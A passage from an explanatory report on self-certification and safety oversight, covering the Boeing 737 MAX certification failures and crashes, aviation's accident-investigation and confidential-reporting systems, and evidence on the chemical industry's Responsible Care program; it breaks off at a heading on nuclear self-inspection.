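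Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA officials who agreed relied on an outdated description of MCAS and did not learn about the more powerful version until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Boeing admitted to the FAA in December 2018 that it had not reassessed how single or multiple failures would affect MCAS after the change. It had also never tested in a simulator how a combination of failures leading to unintended activation would affect pilots. Repeating the safety analysis would have made engineers consider the single sensor again, when the consequences of a false reading had become much worse.

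Another opportunity came in June 2016, when MCAS worked against a pilot during a test flight. An authorized representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings, but Boeing colleagues, especially its test pilots, discounted them. Separately, an engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he did not think so, but added that a pilot who fought MCAS could over time end up with the plane badly out of balance. The representative did not pass the concerns on to the FAA, which certified the MAX in March 2017.

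### What airlines and pilots did not know

Airlines knew the MAX had new engines, but pilots were largely unaware that MCAS existed. In 2017 some foreign airlines asked Boeing about simulator training. Boeing's chief technical pilot opposed it and persuaded at least one airline to go without it. That December he told a colleague that efforts like these saved Boeing "a sick amount" of money.

Boeing also delivered planes with a warning that did not work. The MAX was supposed to alert pilots if its two angle sensors disagreed, a clue that one was faulty. Because of a software error, the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional display, so more than 80 percent of MAX planes lacked a working alert.

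Boeing missed the error when it tested the software in July 2015 and noticed it in August 2017. An authorized representative agreed to postpone the fix until 2020 so that Boeing could release it with a later model. The company drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. By the time of the first crash, of a Lion Air plane, Boeing had delivered about 200 planes without a working alert. The manual it gave Lion Air described the alert as if it worked.

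The FAA did not consider the alert critical to safety, but its acting head told the committee that the alert had to work on every MAX because it was part of the approved design. Its absence was therefore a clearer violation than most of the decisions about MCAS. A representative of the FAA knew about this hidden shortcut and accepted it.

### How the two planes crashed

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished angle sensor to a MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out the problem and told the crew to switch off the electrical power to the stabilizer. They landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabilizer or that the crew had cut its power.

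The next day a different crew took off in the same plane. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's investigators identified nine contributing factors. These included Boeing's assumptions about pilots and its reliance on one sensor, but also the faulty replacement sensor, gaps in the maintenance records and how the crew handled the emergency. Better maintenance or a fuller log entry might have prevented this crash, but the design still allowed one bad sensor to trigger MCAS.

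In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime and kill more than 2,900 people. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX shortly after takeoff, and the plane crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

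By the second crash, MCAS was no longer hidden from the FAA. FAA officials may still have known less than Boeing, but their own analysis predicted more disasters. The second crash is therefore stronger evidence of poor judgment at the FAA than of a failure in delegating certification to Boeing.

### What discovery cost Boeing

Before the crashes, the FAA had rarely made violations expensive for Boeing. By 2015 the agency had 13 open enforcement investigations of Boeing, including cases about falsified records at subcontractors and tools left inside planes. It settled them all for $12 million, and Boeing would owe up to $24 million more if it did not improve. Boeing's gross profit from 2010 to 2015 was more than $80 billion. The settlement also required the two top managers of Boeing's ODA unit to stop advocating for the company, so the FAA knew about the conflict of interest before Boeing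 expanded MCAS.

After the crashes, the FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months (Shepardson, 2021, *US audit report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of Boeing 737 MAX*). In January 2020, Boeing estimated that the crisis would cost it more than $18 billion in total, most of it unrelated to legal penalties.

If Boeing's only gain was avoiding a $400 million bill from Southwest, a loss of $18 billion would outweigh it once the added chance of disaster exceeded about 2.2 percent. The FAA's estimate of 15 further crashes shows that the actual risk was far higher, so Boeing probably underestimated the risk rather than deciding it was worth taking.

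The employees involved faced different incentives. Boeing gave its chief project engineer restricted stock options after the MAX's first flight in 2016, to thank him for keeping to schedule. Later that year it gave the technical pilots an award for their work on training that did not need a simulator. Boeing gave these rewards years before anyone could know whether the decisions were safe.

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid about $2.5 billion and kept certain promises. Most of that sum was compensation for airlines, $500 million was for the victims' families, and $243.6 million was a criminal fine. Prosecutors charged only one individual, the former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

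A panel blew off another MAX in January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to end, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), a post by the families' lawyer. In May the department decided that Boeing had broken its promises. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal.

The department negotiated a new deal in 2025 that dropped the demand for a guilty plea. Under the deal, Boeing had to pay another $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million for the families, and spend $455 million on its own safety, quality and compliance programs, according to Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that prosecutors argued a jury might acquit the company.

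O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He said that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public" but that he had no authority to block it. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on March 31, 2026, so the case ended without a conviction.

Hiding a fault that destroys two planes is extremely expensive for a company, but mainly because of the crashes. If a hidden fault never causes an accident, the precedent is closer to the $12 million settlement.

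### The 2020 reform law

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It addressed several of the gaps that had kept information about MCAS from the FAA:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can take over a safety-critical function without a command from the pilots.
- The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical system on an airliner until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.
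- The FAA approves the individuals whom a manufacturer selects for its ODA unit.
- Supervisors at the manufacturer may not interfere with the unit's work.

The disclosure rule is probably the most important of these for hidden shortcuts. Before it, a representative could withhold the test pilot's result from the FAA without breaking any rule. Now a manufacturer that conceals such a system commits a violation, even if the plane never crashes. But the FAA still has to discover that the manufacturer left something out.

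The law also created an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing's reorganization of its ODA unit had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against the unit's members.

### The door-plug failure

On January 5, 2024, an Alaska Airlines MAX lost a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, a few minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The plane landed, and all 177 people aboard survived, eight with minor injuries.

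The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States, found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair damaged rivets nearby. Nobody recorded the work as required, so no inspector knew to check it, and the plane left the factory without the bolts. The plug stayed attached for about two months of flights, shifting a little at a time.

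In June 2025 the board concluded that Boeing had not given its workers enough training, guidance and oversight to follow its process for removing parts. It also blamed the FAA, whose inspections and audits had failed to make Boeing fix repeated problems with that process. Boeing seems not to have known that the bolts were missing, whereas its engineers had known about the weakness in MCAS and discussed it.

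The door plug case also weakens the argument that delegation was to blame, because the FAA, not Boeing, cleared the Alaska plane to fly. The agency had taken over issuing the final airworthiness certificate for every new MAX in November 2019 and was still issuing all of them in 2023. By the time of the final check, finished interior panels covered the plug, and the check could not make up for the missing record.

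Other evidence suggests that pressure on Boeing's representatives continued after the reform law. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the ODA unit to approve a MAX that the member had decided did not comply, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The member refused, as an independent inspector should. The proposed fine is far smaller than the $12 million settlement of 2015.

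### Why Boeing got its powers back

The FAA withdrew only part of Boeing's delegated authority. It took back the authority to issue final airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and, after production quality problems, for the 787 in 2022. Boeing's representatives could still approve much of the design work, the stage at which MCAS had gone wrong.

FAA officials first moved to return the certificates to Boeing in August 2023, but according to View from the Wing, the Inspector General found that they had no objective criteria for the decision. Inspectors were finding more problems on the 737, and the case for the 787 was based on only three inspections. The door-plug failure then put the plan on hold.

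The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA in May 2025 for three years. From September 29, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks. After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) said that the two had produced "comparable production quality findings," and on July 20, 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing all MAX and 787 certificates. Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the FAA had also raised its limit on MAX production, imposed after the door-plug failure, from 38 planes a month to 47.

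Comparing the results from alternate weeks is a sensible test, since both sets of inspectors saw similar planes. If Boeing's inspectors had been more lenient, they should have reported fewer problems. But they knew the FAA was comparing their work with its own, so they may have been unusually careful. The comparison also cannot reveal faults that both groups miss, such as missing bolts behind a wall panel. The FAA says its inspectors will use the time they save to look for problems earlier in production, where they would have had a better chance of finding the open door plug.

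### Did self-certification cause the crashes?

The best evidence against delegation is that Boeing employees who represented the FAA had important information and did not pass it on to the agency. The committee found four such cases: the test pilot's slow response, the plan to play down MCAS, the concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation, and the broken alert. If FAA employees had been in the meetings where these issues came up, the agency would have known about them.

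Boeing's representatives had reasons to keep quiet. In an internal survey in November 2016, 39 percent of respondents reported "undue pressure," and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey predates the crashes, so hindsight cannot explain the answers. A draft FAA survey from February 2020 found that 54 percent of staff in the agency's certification branch thought it delegated badly, but hindsight may have influenced those answers because they came after the MAX crashes.

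Other evidence suggests delegation was only part of the problem. The FAA itself allowed Boeing to remove MCAS from the manual, decided that pilots did not need simulator training and exempted the MAX from a rule requiring a modern crew-alerting system. It also let the plane keep flying after the first crash. On some issues, including lightning protection on the 787, FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. An agency that did all the certification work itself could still make such decisions.

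FAA engineers would also have depended on Boeing for test data. No rule required the company to disclose the test pilot's result, so they might have received the safety analysis without it and approved MCAS too. Centre for Aviation's *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes* (2021) reports that the Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. That points to a weakness in the process that would remain if different people carried it out.

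Defenders of delegation can also point to the safety record of American airlines. Between 2010 and 2018, they had only one passenger death in an accident while flying more than 10 million flights a year, and manufacturers approved much of their own work throughout this time. But the record excludes both MAX crashes because foreign airlines were flying the planes, even though the planes were American-made and FAA-certified. The record also reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, so it is hard to tell how much delegation contributed.

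The record of aircraft designed under ODA looks less impressive. Before the MAX, regulators grounded the 787 in 2013 because its batteries caught fire. The NTSB found that Boeing's safety assessment had failed to consider the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had not noticed. Nobody died, but the pattern is similar to the MAX's. Two grounded models from one manufacturer are weak evidence about other companies, and the committee investigated only Boeing.

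The FAA could not easily replace Boeing's engineers. View from the Wing roughly estimates that the agency has 400 certification engineers and that Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. Many of Boeing's engineers do no certification work, but the FAA still could not check everything. The FAA told Congress in 2019 that ending delegation entirely would require 10,000 new employees. Many of them would probably have to come from the manufacturers.

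Catching the flaw in MCAS would have required much less. The FAA already intended to review new and safety-critical systems itself, and MCAS was both. A few specialists could have asked why a single sensor was enough if they had been given the test pilot's result, the revised design and the authority to demand a new safety analysis. Delegation made it easier for Boeing to keep such specialists from seeing the flaw, though it did not create the flaw.

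## Why is flying so safe if manufacturers and airlines check themselves?

Boeing employees kept important information about the 737 MAX from the FAA, yet commercial flying as a whole has become safer over the past decade. This is partly because aviation has several ways of finding out what went wrong that do not depend on the company's honesty. These methods work best after a crash and for mistakes in the cockpit, and are much weaker for decisions made in a design office or maintenance hangar.

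### The accident record

IATA (2026), a trade association of more than 370 airlines, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million commercial flights in 2025. Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board. From 2021 to 2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016. IATA also calculates a "fatality risk," which counts a crash that kills half the people on board as half a crash. This averaged 0.12 per million flights from 2021 to 2025. At that rate, someone who took one flight every day would fly for about 23,000 years, on average, before dying in a crash.

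ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, counts accidents differently from IATA. Its *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* gives 85 accidents and 387 deaths in 38 million flights for 2025. ICAO covers only scheduled flights, while IATA includes other commercial flights but leaves out non-fatal accidents that did little damage to the plane. Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025 by ICAO's count, but rose from seven to eight by IATA's. With numbers this small, the five-year rates are more informative than either year-to-year change.

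A single crash can also account for most of a year's deaths. An Air India Boeing 787 lost power and crashed after takeoff from Ahmedabad on June 12, 2025, killing 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. According to Flight Safety Foundation, that was 67 percent of the deaths ICAO counted that year. Investigators had not finished when ICAO published its figures, so nobody can yet say whether a hidden shortcut contributed.

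On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001. Fatal accidents have continued in 2026. In March, a regional jet hit a fire truck while landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York, killing both pilots. In September, a cargo plane overshot a runway in Miami, killing five people.

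From 2021 to 2025, airlines based in Africa averaged 9.37 accidents per million flights, while airlines based in North Asia averaged 0.18. Even for jets alone, the African rate was nearly 40 times higher. Airlines in both regions fly many planes from the same few manufacturers, so most of the difference must come from things other than how manufacturers certify planes, such as runways, maintenance, training and government oversight. A good worldwide safety record is therefore weak evidence that manufacturers check themselves well.

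### Why crashes are hard to hide

An airline cannot conceal the loss of a passenger plane, and the wreckage usually contains a record of what happened. Regulators require airliners to carry a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed and altitude, and a cockpit voice recorder. Both have casings that can survive most crashes. Searchers recovered the recorders of Air France Flight 447 from the floor of the Atlantic almost two years after the plane crashed in 2009. A Paris appeal court did not find Airbus and Air France guilty of corporate manslaughter until May 2026, nearly 17 years after the crash.

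Recorders can also lose evidence. The voice recorder on the Alaska Airlines plane that lost its door plug kept only the last two hours of sound. Nobody switched it off in time after the landing, so it recorded over the flight. Later that year, Congress passed a law requiring recorders that keep 25 hours.

The people who investigate crashes do not work for the airline, the manufacturer or the regulator. Homendy (2026), who chairs the NTSB, describes it as an independent federal agency in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The board was once part of the Transportation Department, but Congress separated them in the 1970s because the board often had to criticize the department's agencies, including the FAA.

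The board still lets the manufacturer, the airline and the unions help gather facts, because they know the plane best, but it writes the analysis without them. It cannot make rules or fine anyone, so it depends on the FAA and others to act on its recommendations. Having no power to punish may help the board, because people have less to lose by talking to its investigators.

International rules make it harder for a manufacturer's home government to control an investigation. The country where an accident or incident happened leads the investigation, and the countries where the plane was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may send representatives. In September 2026, the co-pilot of a flydubai flight reportedly attacked the captain. Arab News' *What the flydubai Flight 1073 incident means for Middle East aviation security* concluded that Saudi Arabia had jurisdiction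 because most of the flight took place over its territory, even though the plane was flying to Israel.

Many countries do not investigate accidents well. IATA found that governments had completed only 63 percent of the required reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023. The figure was 78 percent in North America and 19 percent in Africa. A shortcut that causes a crash may therefore stay hidden if the crash happens in a country without enough investigators.

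### What routine flight data can reveal

Crashes are so rare that learning only from them would be slow, so many airlines also download data from ordinary flights and look for warning signs, such as planes that approach a runway too fast. In the United States, airlines can share this data through a program that the FAA started in 2007. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, pools the data and removes details that would identify an airline or crew. The FAA has promised not to use flight data from an approved airline program to punish anyone, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

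Pooling data helps because a hazard that one airline meets twice a year may show up clearly across twenty airlines. But the data mostly describe how crews fly. They would reveal a pattern of hard landings, but not a test that a manufacturer left out of its safety analysis or a mechanic's signature for an inspection that never took place.

No one has to act on the safety data, either. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) describes repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes in the data available before the collision. In its preliminary report, the board counted 85 times that a helicopter and an airplane came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically in just over three years. The FAA did not analyze the data well enough or correct the problem in time, and it did not act on warnings from its own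 local controllers. As AVweb reported, the board traced the collision mainly to a helicopter route placed close to a runway approach.

This danger was not hidden under the definition used here, because the FAA had the data. The FAA also runs the air traffic control system it regulates, so in this case the government was checking itself. The Army had less information than an airline would have. It had no program for monitoring flight data from helicopters near major airports and took little part in safety reporting systems, so its safety staff did not know that helicopters routinely flew above the permitted altitude.

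### How confidential reporting works

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines.

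The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA took over in 1976 because it had aviation expertise and no power to punish anyone. It runs the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System with FAA funding.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a report of a mistake or hazard. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read it and may call the reporter for details. If the danger seems urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without naming the reporter. They then stamp the date on the part of the form with the reporter's name and return it to the reporter. They remove identifying details from the report before adding it to a public database.

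The stamped slip is useful if the FAA learns of the mistake from another source. The agency can still find that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's license if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
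- The person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

NASA passes on reports of accidents and crimes with the reporter's name attached. The waiver also applies only to the FAA, so an employer that learns of the mistake can still discipline the reporter.

Many airlines have a second program to deal with that problem. Employees report to a committee with one member from the airline, one from the FAA and usually one from the union. All members must normally agree on what to do. If the committee accepts a report, the employee avoids FAA penalties and usually company discipline, but may need further training. The committee does not accept reports involving crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety.

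These exclusions make sense, since otherwise anyone could cheat and then gain immunity by filing a form. But they mean that a manager who deliberately cuts inspections has no reason to report it. A mechanic who saw this could tell NASA in confidence, but the public database would not name the airline. Confidential reporting is therefore better at finding hazards than at catching companies that cheat. It can also help with normalized deviance if the reporter is a newcomer.

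### Southwest Airlines and voluntary disclosure

Airlines can also report their own violations. The FAA does not fine an airline that promptly reports an inadvertent violation, stops it immediately and fixes the cause. This gives airlines a financial reason to report violations, but it works only if someone checks that the violation has stopped.

In March 2007 Southwest Airlines found that it had missed required inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s. The planes had made nearly 60,000 flights since the inspections fell due. The FAA had ordered the inspections because repeated pressurization can weaken the metal. In 1988 part of the fuselage of an Aloha Airlines 737 had torn away in flight, killing a flight attendant.

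Southwest disclosed this to the FAA on March 15. The rules required the airline to ground the planes until it had inspected them, and its disclosure indicated that the violation had ended. But Southwest kept the planes in service until March 23, and they made another 1,451 flights. When the airline inspected them, it found cracks in several.

The FAA supervisor responsible for Southwest's maintenance knew that the planes were still flying and accepted the disclosure anyway. He had a close relationship with a former FAA inspector who managed Southwest's dealings with the agency. One of the supervisor's inspectors, Bobby Boutris, had worried for years about how Southwest tracked these orders, but the supervisor had refused his requests for a formal investigation. Boutris and a colleague, Douglas Peters, eventually took the case to outside investigators and testified before the House Transportation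 Committee in April 2008.

The committee was already investigating when the FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine in March 2008. Southwest settled a year later for $7.5 million, about 1 percent of its 2007 profit of $645 million. No plane had crashed, so without the two inspectors the public might never have heard about this.

The original lapse may have been an honest mistake, which is what voluntary disclosure is for. The failure came afterwards, when the FAA office used the disclosure program to excuse a violation that was still going on. Detecting the violation did not help because the official who found it did not want to act.

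Congress responded in 2012 by barring former FAA inspectors from representing an airline they had overseen in dealings with the FAA until two years after they left the agency. The FAA also began requiring more senior officials to review disclosures. Despite these changes, problems continued at the FAA office that oversees Southwest. In 2020 the Transportation Department's Inspector General reported that the airline had carried 17.2 million passengers on 88 used planes without confirming that they all met US standards, and that the FAA had allowed it to keep flying them.

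### Do customers and investors punish unsafe airlines?

The drop in demand after a crash tends to be brief, and investors do not react very strongly either. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988), Borenstein and Zimmerman found that US airlines' shares lost about 1 percent of their value on average after crashes between 1960 and 1985. For an airline worth $10 billion, that would be $100 million. If the crash killed 200 people, and society valued preventing each death at $13 million, which is close to the figure US transportation officials use, the loss of life alone would come to $2.6 billion.

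Investors seem to care whose fault a crash was. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found that share prices fell when the airline was to blame but found no clear fall when it was not. Market discipline should work this way, but investors still need someone, usually a government investigator, to establish the cause.

If financial pressure leads airlines to take safety shortcuts, less profitable airlines should have more accidents. Rose (1990) tested this in *Profitability and Product Quality* with data on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have higher accident rates afterwards, especially the smaller ones. This fits the theory, though bad management could also cause both low profits and accidents.

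Later studies of the link between airlines' finances and safety have had mixed results. *Financial Health and Airline Safety* (Noronha and Singal, 2004) found that airlines with better credit ratings had fewer mishaps. *Perils and Profits* (Madsen, 2013) studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents and incidents were most likely at airlines close to their profit targets, not at those furthest below. An airline just short of its target may be able to reach it by trimming maintenance, while one far below cannot. If Madsen is right, a regulator that watched only the airlines nearest bankruptcy would miss many of those most tempted to cut corners. The FAA has also stepped up inspections of airlines in financial trouble, which could prevent some of the accidents these studies would otherwise count.

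### Has competition over AI lowered aviation's standards?

Will Hunt looked at whether adopting AI in aviation had set off a race to the bottom, in which competing companies keep lowering their safety standards. His study for the University of California, Berkeley, *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), found little evidence of this and some evidence of a slow race to the top. Gupta (2020), who summarized the study for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes the findings as preliminary.

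According to Gupta, Hunt favors using AI first where a mistake is unlikely to bring down a plane, such as in predicting when parts will need maintenance, planning routes and supporting human decisions. Companies and regulators can use that experience to develop standards before using AI for tasks such as flight control. The study also stresses that countries need consistent rules, because planes and their parts cross borders.

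But regulators have to approve flight-control software before an airline can use it. Their standards call for developers to trace the software's behavior back to written requirements, which is difficult for a neural network that learned its behavior from data. A company that wanted to race ahead would have struggled to do so legally. The finding is therefore better evidence of how companies compete under a strict regulator than of how they behave when left to themselves. Boeing's rush to match the A320neo shows that competition can still weaken safety work in the same industry, at least when the technology seems familiar enough for the regulator to delegate checks to the manufacturer.

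### Which safeguards depend on the state?

Aviation's clearest case of self-regulation is an audit that IATA, the airlines' trade association, requires of its members. Auditors check each airline's management and operations against IATA's own standards. In 2025, airlines on the audit's registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights, while other airlines had 2.55. The audit may explain only part of this gap, because careful airlines from well-regulated countries are probably more likely to join. IATA also has an interest in making its audit look effective. Airlines also monitor their own flight data, and some would probably continue without government involvement.

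Confidential reporting and data sharing depend on both industry and government. Employees and airlines volunteer all the information, but largely because the FAA has promised to limit punishment. That promise would mean little if the FAA never punished anyone. NASA's role matters too, because airlines would have trouble convincing pilots that their employers could not identify them if the airlines ran the database themselves.

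Crash investigation depends almost entirely on the state. Governments require the recorders, pay the investigators and give them legal power to demand evidence. Insurers and investors use the findings, so market discipline also relies partly on public investigators. States do not always do this work well. ICAO gives national safety oversight an average score of 69 percent, and one of the greatest weaknesses it found was in resolving safety problems that governments had already identified.

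## Has self-regulation worked in chemicals and nuclear power?

Aviation's strongest safeguards depend on the state, so its record is weak evidence of what an industry body can achieve alone. The chemical and nuclear power industries each set up a safety scheme after an accident at one company threatened all the others. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, had almost no way to check or punish its members for its first 15 years, and they cut pollution no faster than other companies. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects American nuclear plants and is backed by a regulator, seems to have done better, though there is less evidence for this.

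### How one company's accident hurts its rivals

In December 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The industry's own polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

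Companies in this position suffer for each other's mistakes. Barnett and King give examples from several industries in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008). When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1 percent on average. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall.

A shared fate gives careful companies a reason to make careless ones improve, but also a reason to improve the industry's image, which may be cheaper.

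### What Responsible Care asked of its members

Responsible Care began in Canada, and the main US chemical trade association made it a condition of membership in 1989. Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes on subjects such as process safety, pollution prevention and emergency planning. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company could have complied by using less office paper.

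Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the results. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that members at first had no deadline, and only a consultant knew how each was doing. From 1996 the association gave the names of laggards to a committee of its board, which urged them to do more. Some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure, but the association says it has never expelled anyone. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Antitrust law partly explains the lack of tougher penalties, since it often restricts how competitors can punish each other.

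Outsiders found it hard to check what members were doing. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an advocacy organization, telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 percent responded and only 17 percent of those, about 19 plants, answered every question.

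### Did members pollute less?

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care with other American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. The emissions figures came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report.

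Simply adding up the pounds would have treated food coloring like chlorine gas, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are:

plant's weighted emissions = sum of (pounds of each chemical emitted ÷ that chemical's reportable quantity)

The reportable quantity is the smallest accidental spill that a company has to report. It ranges from 1 pound for highly toxic chemicals to 5,000 pounds for mild ones, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. King and Lenox then compared each plant's total with the total they expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry that year. They counted a company as improving if its plants did better against this benchmark than they had the year before.

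Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They are cautious about saying the program did harm, and more confident that it did not help. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over these years, so without a comparison group the program could easily have looked like a success. The association still publicizes such figures. The trade publication 3E reports that more than 150 companies took part in 2023 and that certain emissions fell.

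The companies that joined tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, so they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. They also tended to pollute more than similar companies and to work in dirtier branches of the industry. Some may have joined to hide poor performance. King and Lenox describe membership as a possible "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike, which would relieve the bad ones of pressure to improve. But members may also have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully.

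Because dirtier companies were more likely to join, a fair test has to separate the effect of the program from the kind of company it attracted. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to do this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods used whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, because the program could not have influenced its decision to join then. They estimate that taking part in the program raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants outside it. Plants in general were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of typical reductions. The estimate would be wrong if early members of the association differed from other companies in some unmeasured way that affected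 pollution.

### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a 69 percent reduction. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in the hospital.

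The slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* show how much this result depends on the statistical model. Member plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. The model estimates that without the program they would have had 4.31, almost four times the rate of non-members. Members tended to be large companies in dirtier branches of the industry, but that is a very big gap to attribute to the kind of company that joined. The result was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 percent, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. A simpler method, which matches members with similar non-members, also found a reduction, but of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

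Both findings could be true because companies bear more of the harm from accidents than from pollution. An explosion injures a company's own workers, damages its plant and raises its insurance and liability costs. Pollution mostly harms other people, and the law did not limit some of the chemicals in the federal database. Preventing accidents can also be cheaper than cutting pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that managers can improve safety by giving it more attention, and that workers will cooperate because they are the ones who get hurt. Having the chief executive sign an annual report may be enough to focus attention on safety, but cutting pollution often requires buying new equipment.

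If this explanation is right, self-regulation works best where companies already have good reasons to be careful and worst where a shortcut mainly harms outsiders, which is where the public most needs it.

### What did mandatory certification change?

Government rules gradually came to require most of the Responsible Care program. Quality Digest reports that 87 percent of the program went beyond legal requirements in 1988 but only 25 percent did by 2002. That year the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, voted to make every member hire an outside auditor. Members had to obtain their first certificate between 2005 and 2007 and renew it every three years.

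Critics had asked for this reform, but researchers have not found that it helped. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the program from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Both studies could have missed small effects, especially on accidents, which are rare. But the auditors certified management practices, and a company can have excellent procedures for measuring its emissions without reducing them.

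In their earlier working paper, Li and colleagues applied a model similar to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's to data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents. Responsible Care may have helped only in its early years, while memories of Bhopal were fresh, or companies outside the program may have caught up.

### How the nuclear industry inspects itself

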